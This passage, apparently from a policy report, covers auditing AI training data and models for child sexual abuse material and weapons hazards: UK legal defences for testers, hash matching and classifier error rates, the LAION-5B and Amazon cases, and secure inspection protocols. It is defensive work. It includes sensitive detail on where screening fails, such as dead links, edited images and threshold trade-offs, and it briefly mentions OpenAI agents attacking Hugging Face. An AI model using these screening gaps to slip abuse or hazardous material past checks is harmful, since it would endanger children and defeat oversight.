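A UK defence applies only to UK offences. If the model runs on a server in the United States, or an American colleague opens the results, federal law on producing and possessing CSAM may still apply, and a British minister cannot waive it. The government described its measure as "one of the first of its kind in the world", so a tester should not assume another country has a matching defence.

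Testers who work outside Britain may still be subject to UK law. Once the image-generator offence is in force, it will apply to UK nationals and to organisations formed under UK law even when they act abroad. A British company whose overseas staff keep a retrained abuse model for study could need both the testing defence under UK law and separate permission in the country where the staff work.

The safest arrangement is probably to keep the model, the testers and all the generated images in the United Kingdom. An American developer might then have to send its weights to a British site or run the model on British servers, and it may not want to do either for an outside auditor.

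### Missing offences

Section 112 lists no terrorism or weapons offences, so an authorised person who tests a model for bomb-making instructions or biological weapons advice would still be subject to any laws that apply to that material. The Secretary of State can change the list by regulations, and read literally, this power might allow the addition of offences outside the law on sexual and obscene material. But the sections concern "obscenity etc offences", and the government's memorandum justified the power as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images, so using it to add weapons offences would be hard to justify.

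The testing list also has a smaller gap, closer to the Act's purpose. Section 67H, which the Act creates, makes it an offence to possess or publish realistic pornographic images of sexual activity in which a participant is, or is pretending to be, under 16, but the list omits it. The government had warned in the memorandum that Parliament might forget to update the list when it created new offences, and that may have happened here. Ministers may instead have thought the addition unnecessary, because someone charged under section 67H can prove that they had a "legitimate reason" for possessing or publishing the image. But a tester would have to prove this in court after being charged, whereas an authorisation would give some assurance beforehand.

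### Crime prevention, Ofcom and the security services

The new image-generator offence has other defences that do not require authorisation as a tester. A defendant has a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. Members of the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have a defence when doing their agency's work. So does anyone who works for Ofcom, the communications regulator, or assists it with its online safety functions. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that the Ofcom and intelligence defences follow those in the Protection of Children Act 1978.

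An auditor could try to use the crime-prevention defence, since testing a model's safeguards is meant to stop offenders from getting past them. This would be risky because the auditor would have to prove that purpose in court, and the government evidently does not think existing law protects testers adequately. It said in the memorandum that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images.

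The Ofcom defence looks more promising for an outside specialist because it covers people who assist the regulator. But the specialist must be acting for Ofcom's online safety work, not for a developer or its customers. That work did not cover every AI system when the bill was going through Parliament. Mondaq reported in early 2026 that standalone chatbots did not fit neatly within the Online Safety Act, and that the government planned to bring them under the Act's illegal content duties.

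The IWF already has special permission to work with abuse images. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) describes it as one of only a few organisations in the world licensed to search actively for such content. But finding images that offenders have put online differs from asking a model to make new ones, and the government's plan to name the IWF as an authorised tester suggests that its existing permission does not clearly cover such testing. Working with the IWF would not necessarily bring an auditor's own testing under the charity's permission.

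### Whether testing should be compulsory

The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), a British charity, wants the government to make developers use the new testing power and to make testing a required part of product design. Its policy manager for child safety online, Rani Govender, told the BBC that "this cannot be optional" if it is to make a real difference for children.

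The government presents the measure as a way to empower developers and trusted organisations. It has chosen to permit testing, but neither section 111 nor section 112 requires anyone to test. According to ITPro's *Reports*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that the government would consider regulation to force AI testing before deployment if it were needed. He was responding to worries about rogue AI and cybersecurity, so this was not a promise about CSAM.

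Britain is more willing to impose duties on online services. Ofcom plans to require certain services to use automated tools to find previously unknown CSAM, and to expand the matching of uploads against known images. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, these duties are expected to begin in early 2027 if Parliament approves them. The tools would catch some AI-generated CSAM, but the duties would not require developers to test their models.

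The NSPCC is right that permission alone will mainly help companies that already want to test. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to apply. Legal risk may be one reason Kale and colleagues found so few reported CSAM evaluations. If the government authorises testers and most developers still avoid them, fear of prosecution will be a much less convincing reason for the lack of testing.

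A testing duty on every developer would be hard to combine with a scheme that authorises only a few organisations. The government would either have to let many more companies generate CSAM, including some with poor security, or make developers submit their models to a few specialist testers. The second option seems better for security and independence. It would need enough specialists to avoid long delays, and a way to deal with foreign developers who release their models for anyone to download and never apply for permission in Britain.

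## Screening a dataset without opening its files

An auditor with no legal right to hold CSAM can still find out whether a dataset contains it, because software can compare files with records of known abuse images without displaying them. Whoever runs the software still needs the files, so in the simplest arrangement the developer computes a fingerprint of every file in its training set, a hotline compares the fingerprints with its list, and the auditor receives the number of matches. The auditor depends on the developer to fingerprint every file and on the hotline to have a good list.

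### Matching known images

Hash matching starts with a program that turns each file into a short code, called a hash. With an exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, identical files always have the same code, but changing a single pixel produces an unrelated one. Accidental false matches are so rare that an auditor can ignore them, but a resized copy will not match. Developers routinely resize pictures before training, so an auditor should ask for hashes of the files as the developer first collected them.

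A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so similar pictures have similar hashes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known tool of this kind. The software measures the distance between two hashes and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that look similar. If a developer says it "hash matched" its data, the auditor needs to know which kind of hash it used and, for a perceptual hash, what threshold it set.

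Hotlines compile the hash lists. When their analysts judge a reported image to be illegal, they add its hash to a database. Hash matching therefore misses any illegal image that hotline analysts have not yet assessed, however good the software is.

### Looking for unlisted images

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to score new pictures, in this case for how likely they are to show child abuse. It can flag an image that nobody has reported, but it makes far more mistakes than an exact hash because it has to estimate things like a person's age. Few organisations can lawfully train one on real CSAM, so an auditor will usually have to use somebody else's and take its published error rates partly on trust.

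An embedding similarity search starts from an image that an authorised body has already confirmed as abuse material. The software compares that image's embedding with those of the other images in the dataset and returns the k closest images, a method called k-nearest neighbours search. Other images from the same abuse series will tend to be close, but so will harmless images with a similar setting or pose. Because the search needs a confirmed image to start from, it is biased towards the kinds of image that hotlines already know.

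Both methods produce candidates, which somebody with legal authority must then check.

### The LAION-5B audit

David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, used all of these methods on LAION-5B in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Fortune reports that he began the work in September 2023 after a tip from another researcher, who had seen worrying keywords in a public dataset's captions and suspected it might contain CSAM.

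1. Thiel chose which entries to check. LAION-5B stores a caption and other metadata with each link, including an automated prediction of whether the picture is unsafe, and 404 Media describes these safety labels as his starting point. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), he examined more than 32 million entries, or about one in 180.
2. He compared these entries with known CSAM, mostly using PhotoDNA. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports 27 matches in one part of the dataset.
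3. The team sent the addresses of those 27 to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which could lawfully confirm what they showed.
4. Thiel then ran a nearest-neighbour search around each of the 27 to find similar pictures that might not be on any list, and outside parties checked the new candidates.

The Stanford Internet Observatory says its researchers did not view any abuse content. 404 Media reported that the audit found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. The other 2,218 may also include abuse content, because the Canadian centre confirmed matches only "where possible" and nobody can confirm a picture that has gone offline.

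The 1,008 probably include both images that an analyst had assessed and images that were only very likely to be illegal. The Register credits PhotoDNA with validating them, while LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, describes them as links to "CSAM" or "likely CSAM".

Thiel calls the total "a significant undercount". This is plausible, because the 32 million entries would not have included an abuse image that LAION's software had wrongly labelled safe. But he reports in his abstract that outside parties verified many of the new candidates, which is good evidence that similarity search and classifiers can find CSAM that hash matching would miss. Stanford scanned only LAION-5B for the report, so the result does not extend to other public collections, which may contain similar images.

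### LAION's cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) describes how it cleaned the dataset without opening a link. It compared hashes from the IWF, the Canadian centre and Thiel with hashes of the original pictures, which it had computed in early 2023 so that nobody could secretly swap in different ones.

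| Who supplied the hashes | Number of hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, leaving about 5.53 billion link-caption pairs. The matches in the table add up to 2,861. LAION does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that some links matched more than one list.

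The results depended heavily on the choice of hash list. The IWF first supplied 1.5 million hashes, which produced 11 matches, and a longer version raised the total to 18. The Canadian list found more than a thousand known images in the same dataset, so an auditor who had used only the IWF's list could honestly have reported just 18. Thiel's short list did best because it came from searching this dataset.

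LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to potential CSAM that its partners knew of. It argues that about 1,228 of these were probably dead, because Stanford had found only 1,008 live ones. The bound applies only to exact hash matches with the partners' lists as they stood in July 2024, so it excludes resized copies of known images and everything that no hotline had listed. The total therefore does not refute claims of "many thousands" of links, although LAION argues that it does.

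Dead links also matter less for auditing an old model than LAION suggests. A developer who downloaded the pictures in 2022 may well have got ones that have since disappeared, and may have trained the model on them. For that developer, 2,236 is a more relevant starting figure than 1,008.

LAION sensibly deleted the matching links along with tens of millions of other entries, because a list of those links alone would have led readers to the images. Anyone with an old copy can delete whatever the new version lacks without learning which entries matched. LAION admits that the filters it built before the original release let the matching links through, and it now advises anyone who collects pictures from the web to get hash lists from hotlines.

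LAION complains that it learnt of Stanford's findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Stanford had sent the addresses to the hotlines, which can get images removed from websites, but only LAION could stop distributing its own list. An auditor who finds CSAM in a public dataset should probably tell both the hotlines and the distributor, and give the distributor enough time to withdraw the data before news coverage draws attention to it.

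### Why most alarms are false

Illegal images are so rare in large datasets that most of the images a classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose a dataset contains a billion images, of which 1,000 are illegal, and a classifier flags 90% of the illegal images (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It would find 900 illegal images and miss 100, but it would also wrongly flag about a million harmless images.

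Only about 900 of the million flagged images, or one in 1,100, are illegal. Reporting all of them as suspected abuse images would overstate the number by a factor of about a thousand, and reporting none would miss the 900 real ones. The scores cannot identify which images are illegal, so a person with legal authority has to look at them. One reviewer spending ten seconds on each image and working 40 hours a week would need more than a year, and the work is psychologically harmful.

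A second classifier could reduce the number of flagged files. If it had the same error rates as the first and erred independently, 810 illegal images and about 1,000 harmless ones would remain flagged, while the number of missed illegal images would rise to 190. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult pictures, so the improvement would be smaller. An auditor who only wants an estimate could instead ask a hotline to review a random sample of the files flagged by the first classifier. A sample of 10,000 would contain about nine illegal images, which is enough for a rough estimate, and the hotline's staff would view far fewer files.

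The 100 missed images are scattered among nearly a billion files that the classifier did not flag, so even a random sample of a million of those files would probably contain none of them. An auditor could instead estimate the classifier's sensitivity by running it on files in the same dataset that a hash list has already identified. This estimate would probably be too high, because the classifier may have been trained on some of the same images.

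The odds of finding illegal material are much better in a small collection that contains a higher proportion of it. In NudeNet, the dataset over which Google suspended Mark Russo's accounts, the Canadian centre identified nearly 680 images in 2025, or about one in 1,000. LAION removed about one link in 2.6 million. The comparison is rough because the two reviews used different methods.

| Illustrative result, with the same classifier | A billion images, 1,000 illegal | 700,000 images, 680 illegal |
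|---|---|---|
| Illegal images flagged | 900 | 612 |
| Illegal images missed | 100 | 68 |
| False alarms | About 1,000,000 | About 700 |
| Share of flagged images that are illegal | About 1 in 1,100 | Nearly half |

A classifier would probably do worse on NudeNet than the table suggests, because the collection contains a lot of adult nudity that software can easily mistake for abuse of older teenagers.

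### Amazon's million reports

*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (The Star, January 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, revealed that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports about its AI training data in 2025. Amazon said its software had compared the files with hashes of known CSAM, using a deliberately "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives. Before training its models, Amazon removed everything the software flagged.

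NCMEC could do almost nothing with the reports. Amazon had obtained the data from outside sources, mostly the public web, and gave little or no information about where each file came from. Without that information, NCMEC could not trace an image or ask a website to remove it, and the police had no lead on an offender or a child in danger. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that her team had called the reports "inactionable".

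In her January 2026 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn added that the reports had included neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC therefore could not check whether Amazon's matches were right. It told her that it had learnt about the false positives only the week before.

NCMEC's totals for AI-related reports misled almost everyone who relied on them, because its reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for anything from an AI-made image to an old photograph in a training set. When NCMEC announced 485,000 such reports for the first half of 2025, the *New York Times* described a flood of AI-generated images. About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, which says none involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn corrected the newspaper's mistake, but at first she mistook all 380,000 for real matches with known CSAM.

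Amazon gave its final count in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley on 22 April (Amazon, 2026). It had reported 1,098,047 items in 2025. After human review, it concluded that 4,376 were CSAM and the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) were false positives. It retracted the false reports and gave NCMEC the addresses of the confirmed images where it had them.

These figures are close to those in the illustrative example, although Amazon used hash matching instead of a classifier. Amazon says in its transparency report for 2025 that it scanned "billions of pieces" of public content. If that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged fewer than six in every 10,000 harmless files. Even so, false alarms outnumbered real matches by 250 to one. Amazon has not said how many abuse images its software missed, so the 4,376 could be most of the CSAM in the data or a small part of it.

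A loose threshold was reasonable for cleaning the data, because a developer with billions of pictures loses very little by discarding a million harmless ones. Amazon's mistake was sending the same results to NCMEC without checking them. It knew how to check them, because human reviewers verify the matches at Amazon Photos, its picture storage service, according to the same transparency report.

Amazon also seems to have made its results hard to check by design. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had deliberately built its systems not to collect or keep details of the files or the users connected with them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Keeping less data can protect users' privacy, but a public web page's address is not very private, and an auditor needs it for the same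 reasons NCMEC does. Amazon later supplied some addresses, so at least some of the information still existed.

By August 2026, people at Amazon were confirming matches from the public web before reporting them, and the reports included source addresses, file names and the files themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* credits Senator Grassley's inquiry for the change, and NCMEC agrees that the inquiry helped.

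Other developers find CSAM in training data too. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had reported some, while Anthropic said that it scanned its data but had not reported any. McNulty said that the other companies made few reports, and that these were detailed enough for the police to use. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 12,000 such reports in 2025, excluding Amazon's. This is well above Amazon's confirmed total, but nobody has published how many of the 12,000 were confirmed by human review. An auditor should not rank developers by these numbers, since a company may report nothing because its data is clean, because it used a short list, or because it collected fewer pictures.

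### What a clean result proves

If a hotline compares every hash that a developer submits and finds no matches, the auditor can say that none of the submitted hashes matched a particular list on a particular date at a particular threshold. This is useful evidence because a careful developer has the least excuse for missing known images. It does not show that the data contains no CSAM, let alone that the model cannot produce it.

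Dead links weaken a clean result for datasets that consist of web addresses. Software cannot classify or perceptually hash a picture it can no longer download, so the auditor should ask how many links failed and report that number alongside the matches. A link can also lead to a different picture from the one the developer used. Hashes from the time of collection help with both problems, as LAION's did, provided the developer computed them before anyone had a reason to tamper with them.

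Edited images are mainly a problem for exact matching. Perceptual hashes catch many altered copies, but a large enough change defeats them too, and loosening the threshold to compensate soon produces false alarms on the scale of Amazon's million. An auditor could run a strict match over the whole dataset and a looser one over the entries that other evidence makes suspicious, then send only the second group for review.

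New AI-generated images are harder to find, because hotlines may have no earlier copy to hash. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports they received from 2023 to 2025. The companies that sent the reports had labelled only about 11,000 as AI-generated, so auditors cannot rely on companies' labels to find them. The problem is likely to grow as developers train on images made by other models. A classifier might find some of these images, but it would also produce false alarms.

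Hotlines keep their hash lists private because offenders could misuse them, so the public cannot check a clean result, and even the auditor may not know how complete the list was. LAION suggests mixing the real hashes with a very large number of irrelevant ones, which would let researchers filter their data without learning which ones were real. Judging by their published material, hotlines have not adopted this idea for general use. Until they do, an auditor should ask for matches against at least two hotlines' lists.

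The auditor can also test the screening with harmless files. If the training data comes from the public web, the auditor can choose ordinary pictures that ought to be in it and ask the hotline to add their hashes to the comparison without telling the developer. If those pictures produce no matches, the developer left files out of the screening, altered them before hashing, or never collected them, and the auditor should find out which before reporting that the dataset is clean.

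## Supervised inspection where the data is held

Hash matching gives an auditor a number of matches, but it doesn't explain why the developer's filter missed those files or whether the rest of the data is what the developer says it is. To answer questions like these, an auditor can examine the data on the premises of whoever holds it, and leave with findings but no copy. A full inspection of hazardous material would go roughly like this:

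1. The holder and the auditor agree on the questions, the methods and who will settle disputes.
2. The holder, or preferably a public authority, checks each inspector's identity, background and legal right to see the material.
3. The auditor submits any software in advance, and the holder tests and installs it.
4. The inspectors work in a locked room at a terminal with no internet access, and leave their phones, cameras and storage devices outside.
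5. The terminal logs every search and every file that an inspector opens.
6. A reviewer checks the notes and results for hazardous details.
7. The inspectors leave with the approved findings only.

Limiting inspectors to agreed questions stops them from browsing, but it can also stop them from following up on unexpected findings. The researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face had only seven questions. An auditor should ask for the right to add questions during the visit, provided the new questions concern the same data and don't require weaker safeguards.

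### The copyright cases against OpenAI

Lawyers in copyright cases have already inspected AI training data under rules like these. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of the writers Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay view its training data, which Futurism described as the first time the company had given outsiders such access. A federal magistrate judge in California adopted the two sides' protocol, which required a secure room and a computer without internet access, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

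The New York Times and other newspapers negotiated their own terms with OpenAI for inspecting its training data. A judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the terms on 4 October 2024 in the *Stipulation and Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). OpenAI could hold the inspection at its San Francisco offices or another secure location. It had to open the room during business hours on five days' notice, and make a reasonable effort to keep the data available around the clock when the newspapers needed to run long automated searches. The inspectors used a laptop that could connect to the computer holding the data but not to any unauthorised machine. OpenAI also had to give them a directory of the data beforehand, with a short guide to its layout and how to search it.

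The newspapers had to name each inspector at least five business days before that person's first session. Inspectors signed a non-disclosure agreement, showed government photo identification and signed a log of their arrival and departure times.

Nobody could bring a phone, camera or storage device into the room. Inspectors took notes on a separate computer, and at the end of the day they could copy the notes to a device while OpenAI supervised. Inspectors could not encrypt their notes, which could include search hits, file sizes, match scores and the identity of particular files, but not the training data. OpenAI could watch from outside the room, but only to prevent unauthorised copying. It had to provide a nearby room with internet access where the inspectors could talk without being monitored.

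OpenAI had to supply adequate tools for viewing and searching the data. Inspectors who wanted to use their own software had to pay for it and deliver a licensed copy seven days in advance. OpenAI could reject software that the review did not reasonably need, but could not unreasonably withhold its approval.

If the newspapers wanted extracts for court papers, inspectors saved them in a special folder with the file names and line numbers. OpenAI then had seven business days to provide the extracts or object that the request was excessive, unjustified or not for a permitted purpose. After an objection, the two sides had three business days to discuss it, and the newspapers could then ask the judge to decide. An auditor working under a private contract has no judge already assigned, so the contract needs to name someone who can overrule the developer quickly.

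Other developers have accepted similar terms. A *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) also provides for inspecting Anthropic's data in a secure room on an offline computer. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets terms for Microsoft that are almost identical to OpenAI's but cover only post-training data, which developers use to refine a model after its main training. Microsoft said it had taken no part in the other stages of training, and the plaintiffs reserved the right to dispute this. Inspectors also need a way to challenge what data the developer provides.

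### The lost search results

The newspapers lost some of their inspection work within weeks. Starting on 1 November 2024, their lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching the training data on two virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one) that OpenAI had provided. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased all the search data on one of the machines, according to a letter from the lawyers described in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, put the loss at a week of results, while eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reported that the newspapers had to redo weeks of work at significant cost. This account comes from the newspapers suing OpenAI, but even they called the deletion accidental.

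The October order required a log of who entered the room, but not a log of the inspectors' searches or backups of their work. A second copy of the results, outside the engineers' control, would have prevented most of the damage. A log of the searches would at least have let the newspapers repeat them without reconstructing what they had done.

Query logs would also help catch an inspector who looked for something outside the agreed questions. But they would show the developer exactly what the auditor tested. The best compromise is probably to give the logs to a third party, who opens them only if someone suspects a leak or disputes a finding.

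### Which terms suit illegal material

The terms in these cases protect trade secrets and copyrighted text. OpenAI could lawfully show its data to anyone, and the newspapers' lawyers could lawfully read it, so the protocol only had to stop the data from spreading. Identity checks, entry logs, advance approval of software and the ban on devices would be just as useful for CSAM or weapons-related test questions.

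The rule on notes would be too lax for dangerous AI material. It let inspectors identify particular files in their notes, but in a dataset of web links this could lead a reader to an abuse image. When a model is tested on weapons questions, an inspector's paraphrase of an answer from memory could do as much harm as an exact copy. Someone independent of the developer therefore has to read the notes as well as watch the inspectors copy them.

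Extracts are a bigger problem, because handing over even one extract of CSAM could be an offence for both the supplier and the recipient. By contrast, a court can order a developer to hand over a copy of confidential data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order for OpenAI to produce one dataset under a security protocol that the court kept sealed.

A locked room would not make it lawful for an auditor to view the data. The police or a hotline would need to hold it, and one of their own staff would probably have to operate the terminal while the auditor asked questions.

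Giving people different levels of access also helps. The *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025) bars a company's in-house lawyers from seeing the most sensitive material, but lets them read an expert's report with that material redacted. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI audits, in which only some auditors see certain information, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. For weapons-related material, this would reduce the number of people who could leak an answer.

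### Running code on police-held images

With code-to-data access, the auditor avoids viewing the data by sending a program to examine it. Researchers in Brazil have used this approach with abuse images held by the Federal Police.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022) wanted to describe a police dataset to other researchers without showing it to them. The dataset contained 2,138 images, including abuse images, adult pornography and ordinary pictures. They chose existing software to detect faces, estimate ages, and recognise pornography, objects and types of room. One police expert handled all the sensitive data, and so presumably ran the software. The expert also spot-checked results at random to confirm that they belonged to the right images. The researchers received only charts of totals and correlations.

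The charts still showed that most of the children were light-skinned, whereas Brazilian reports of sexual abuse most often concern black and brown girls. Forensic experts told the researchers that most of the abuse material seized in Brazil appears to come from abroad, which might explain the difference. An auditor could learn from this that a detection tool that scored well on this dataset could do worse for many Brazilian victims.

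The researchers could compare some of the software's results with the dataset creators' existing labels, but they could not open a picture to find out why the two differed. For example, the scene classifier reported a suspicious number of ice floes, and only someone who could see the images could confirm that these were errors. The researchers also had to trust the police's word that the files were as described and that the software had run correctly.

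An auditor could check whether the program ran correctly by sending some lawful pictures with it. If the holder runs the program on these pictures and the real dataset together, the auditor can compare the results for the lawful pictures with their own. This would catch a broken or altered program, but not a holder who had left out part of the real dataset.

In *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of partnership to test a new model. They trained it on public photographs to recognise types of room, which can help police sort seized images. A Federal Police agent then labelled 374 randomly chosen images from an internal collection of 4,592 and worked with the researchers on the final tests. No part of the model was trained on abuse images, so police forces could share it without the risk that someone would extract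 those images from it.

| Test | Public photographs | Police images |
|---|---|---|
| With five labelled examples of each room type from the same collection | 73.5% accuracy | 63.4% accuracy |
| With five public examples of each room type | 69.3% accuracy | 43.4% balanced accuracy |

Balanced accuracy gives each room type equal weight, so the figures in the second row are not strictly comparable. Even so, the model clearly did worse on the police images, and an auditor with only the public photographs would have overestimated its performance. Officers suggested a likely reason when they told the researchers that the bedrooms in the public dataset looked "magazine-like", unlike many real ones.

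In this case the police held the images, labelled them and helped run the tests, and one author is affiliated with the Federal Police. This arrangement is reasonable for research that outsiders could not otherwise do. If the police were checking a tool they had built or bought, an auditor would want a different body to label the images and run the program.

### Access through hotlines and the UK police database

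A Polish project shows how a hotline can give researchers limited access. *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (Gutfeter, 2024) describes models that researchers could run on an isolated server at NASK, the institute that operates the Polish hotline Dyżurnet. The researchers could analyse total scores and preview legal images, but only the hotline's staff could view restricted images.

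The Polish arrangement gives researchers more control than the Brazilian one, because they run the tests and can look at some of the mistakes on legal images. But the CSAM category contained fewer than 50 images. If a classifier caught 45 out of 50, its true detection rate on similar images could plausibly be anywhere from just under 80% to about 96%. An auditor who receives only a percentage should ask how many images it is based on.

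The British police have a much better-known collection, the Child Abuse Image Database. According to Coelho and colleagues, the UK government forbids training models on it, even when police officers handle the images. Testing a finished model differs from training because it need not change the model's weights, but an auditor would want written confirmation that the rule allows testing.

Companies that build online safety tools still struggle to access police and government databases, according to the *Data landscape review report 2024 to 2025* (2026) for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The review drew partly on 13 interviews and nine survey responses, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. An independent auditor would probably face at least as much difficulty.

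### The Five Safes

Research data centres let outsiders work with confidential records, such as tax or health data. Many of them use a framework called the Five Safes to judge whether the project, people, setting, data and outputs are safe.

Suppose a hotline holds 2,000 images that software flagged in a developer's training data. An auditor wants to know how many are really CSAM and why the developer's filters missed them.

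| Rule | Question for a data centre | Terms for the flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | The auditor may investigate those two questions only, and must apply again to study anything else |
| Safe people | Will the users handle the data properly? | Hotline analysts view the images; trained auditors design the tests and see the results |
| Safe settings | Does the place prevent misuse? | The auditor's program runs on an isolated server at the hotline, which logs every query |
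| Safe data | Could the data expose anyone? | The auditor may see collection dates and filter scores, but no images or web addresses |
| Safe outputs | Could the results expose anyone? | A hotline reviewer releases totals, combines very small groups and withholds results for individual images |

"Safe data" is the hardest rule to apply, so the other rules have to be stricter. Tax records are still useful after a data centre removes the names, but blurring a child's face does not make an abuse image legal or harmless. The holder could remove the answers from a test of a model's weapons knowledge, but then the auditor couldn't check the scoring.

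A "statistics only" rule is also not enough to ensure safe outputs. Laranjeira and colleagues published charts in which some categories contained a single image, and data centres often suppress such small counts. They also showed a few patches of skin from the dataset, each six pixels square, to illustrate its range of skin tones. These patches almost certainly identify nobody, but they are fragments of images rather than statistics, so the holder should decide in advance whether to release them.

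The same researchers refused to release embeddings because someone might use them to generate synthetic abuse images. This is a good rule for auditors too. The output rules should name embeddings, because a file of numbers looks harmless to a reviewer checking for pictures.

### Protecting reviewers and the people in the images

A person still has to look at the images that software cannot classify. Coelho and colleagues describe a mental health crisis in units that investigate child sexual abuse, and cite it as a reason not to ask officers to label large datasets.

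The surest way to protect reviewers is to show them fewer images. In the example above, the auditor could use a random sample of 400 to estimate the share of CSAM among the 2,000 flagged images to within about five percentage points. That sample would be enough to judge the filter, but not to remove every illegal image or find the children shown in them. If hotline analysts have to assess all 2,000 for those purposes, the auditor should use their decisions instead of asking for another review.

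Reviewers can also start with blurred or greyscale images, turn off the sound on videos and work in short sessions. However, blurring may hide details that show someone's age, and a reviewer who has to remove the blur sees the original anyway. Greyscale removes colours that might help to identify a place. Time limits reduce each person's daily exposure but may mean that more people see the material. An auditor should record which measures the reviewers used, because they could affect the error rate as well as the reviewers' health.

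A second opinion improves accuracy and is often worth having when the person's age is uncertain, though it doubles the number of viewings. Laranjeira and colleagues cite research in which experts on child and adolescent development mistook young-looking adult women for adolescents in two out of three images. Sending only the disputed images to a second reviewer would be a sensible compromise.

The people in the images also have an interest in the inspection, but auditors can rarely ask for their consent because, according to Laranjeira and colleagues, the police do not know who most of them are. Kale and colleagues want developers to consult survivors about cleaning datasets and the risk of revictimisation. Auditors could also consult survivors before agreeing on an inspection protocol. Survivors might, for example, accept a single review by a hotline but object to repeated use of the same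 images as a test set.

Closer examination sometimes serves these interests. A newly found image may show a child who is still in danger, and someone may need to study it closely to locate the child. The audit contract should therefore provide that no confidentiality clause or dispute over findings can delay a report to a hotline or the police.

### Destroying files and keeping evidence

Destroying the files protects the people in them and removes the risk of a leak, but it also prevents another auditor from checking the result. A developer could delete the evidence of a bad filter and describe the deletion as responsible data cleaning.

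OpenAI's chat logs raised a similar conflict between privacy and evidence. In May 2025 the New York court ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) explains. OpenAI objected, but a judge upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

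The order preserved evidence for the newspapers, but it also kept chats that users had expected OpenAI to delete. Most of those users presumably had nothing to do with the case. An audit contract can avoid some of this problem by specifying before the inspection which files to keep, who will keep them and when they will be destroyed.

For CSAM, the police or a hotline should hold any files that a repeat audit would need. In the United States, an auditor who expects a dispute should ask for a second check before the provider's one-year preservation duty ends. The auditor can keep the program, the totals, the query log and the version of the hash list. Exact hashes would let the holder prove later that it still had the same files. Perceptual hashes are less suitable because they may reveal details of the images. Coelho and colleagues cite attacks that recovered such details from the hashes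 of one perceptual system, Apple's NeuralHash.

A weapons test that is lawful to possess is easier to keep. A trusted custodian can store an encrypted copy and let the next auditor inspect it under the same conditions. Whatever the material, the holder also needs to delete temporary files, thumbnails and backups from the inspection once nobody needs them. Two people should sign a record of what they deleted and when, although this cannot prove that nobody made another copy.

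## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

In a supervised inspection, only one side has secrets, but when an auditor wants to test a model on weapons questions, both sides do. Both need a score they can trust. The auditor won't share a hazardous test set, because the developer could train on it and any extra copy could leak, while the developer wants to keep its model's weights private because they are very expensive to produce and could be dangerous if misused.

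Auditors usually compromise by sending their questions through the developer's ordinary interface, under a contract that forbids the developer from logging them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the developer still receives the questions in plain text and could accidentally include them in later training data. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret.

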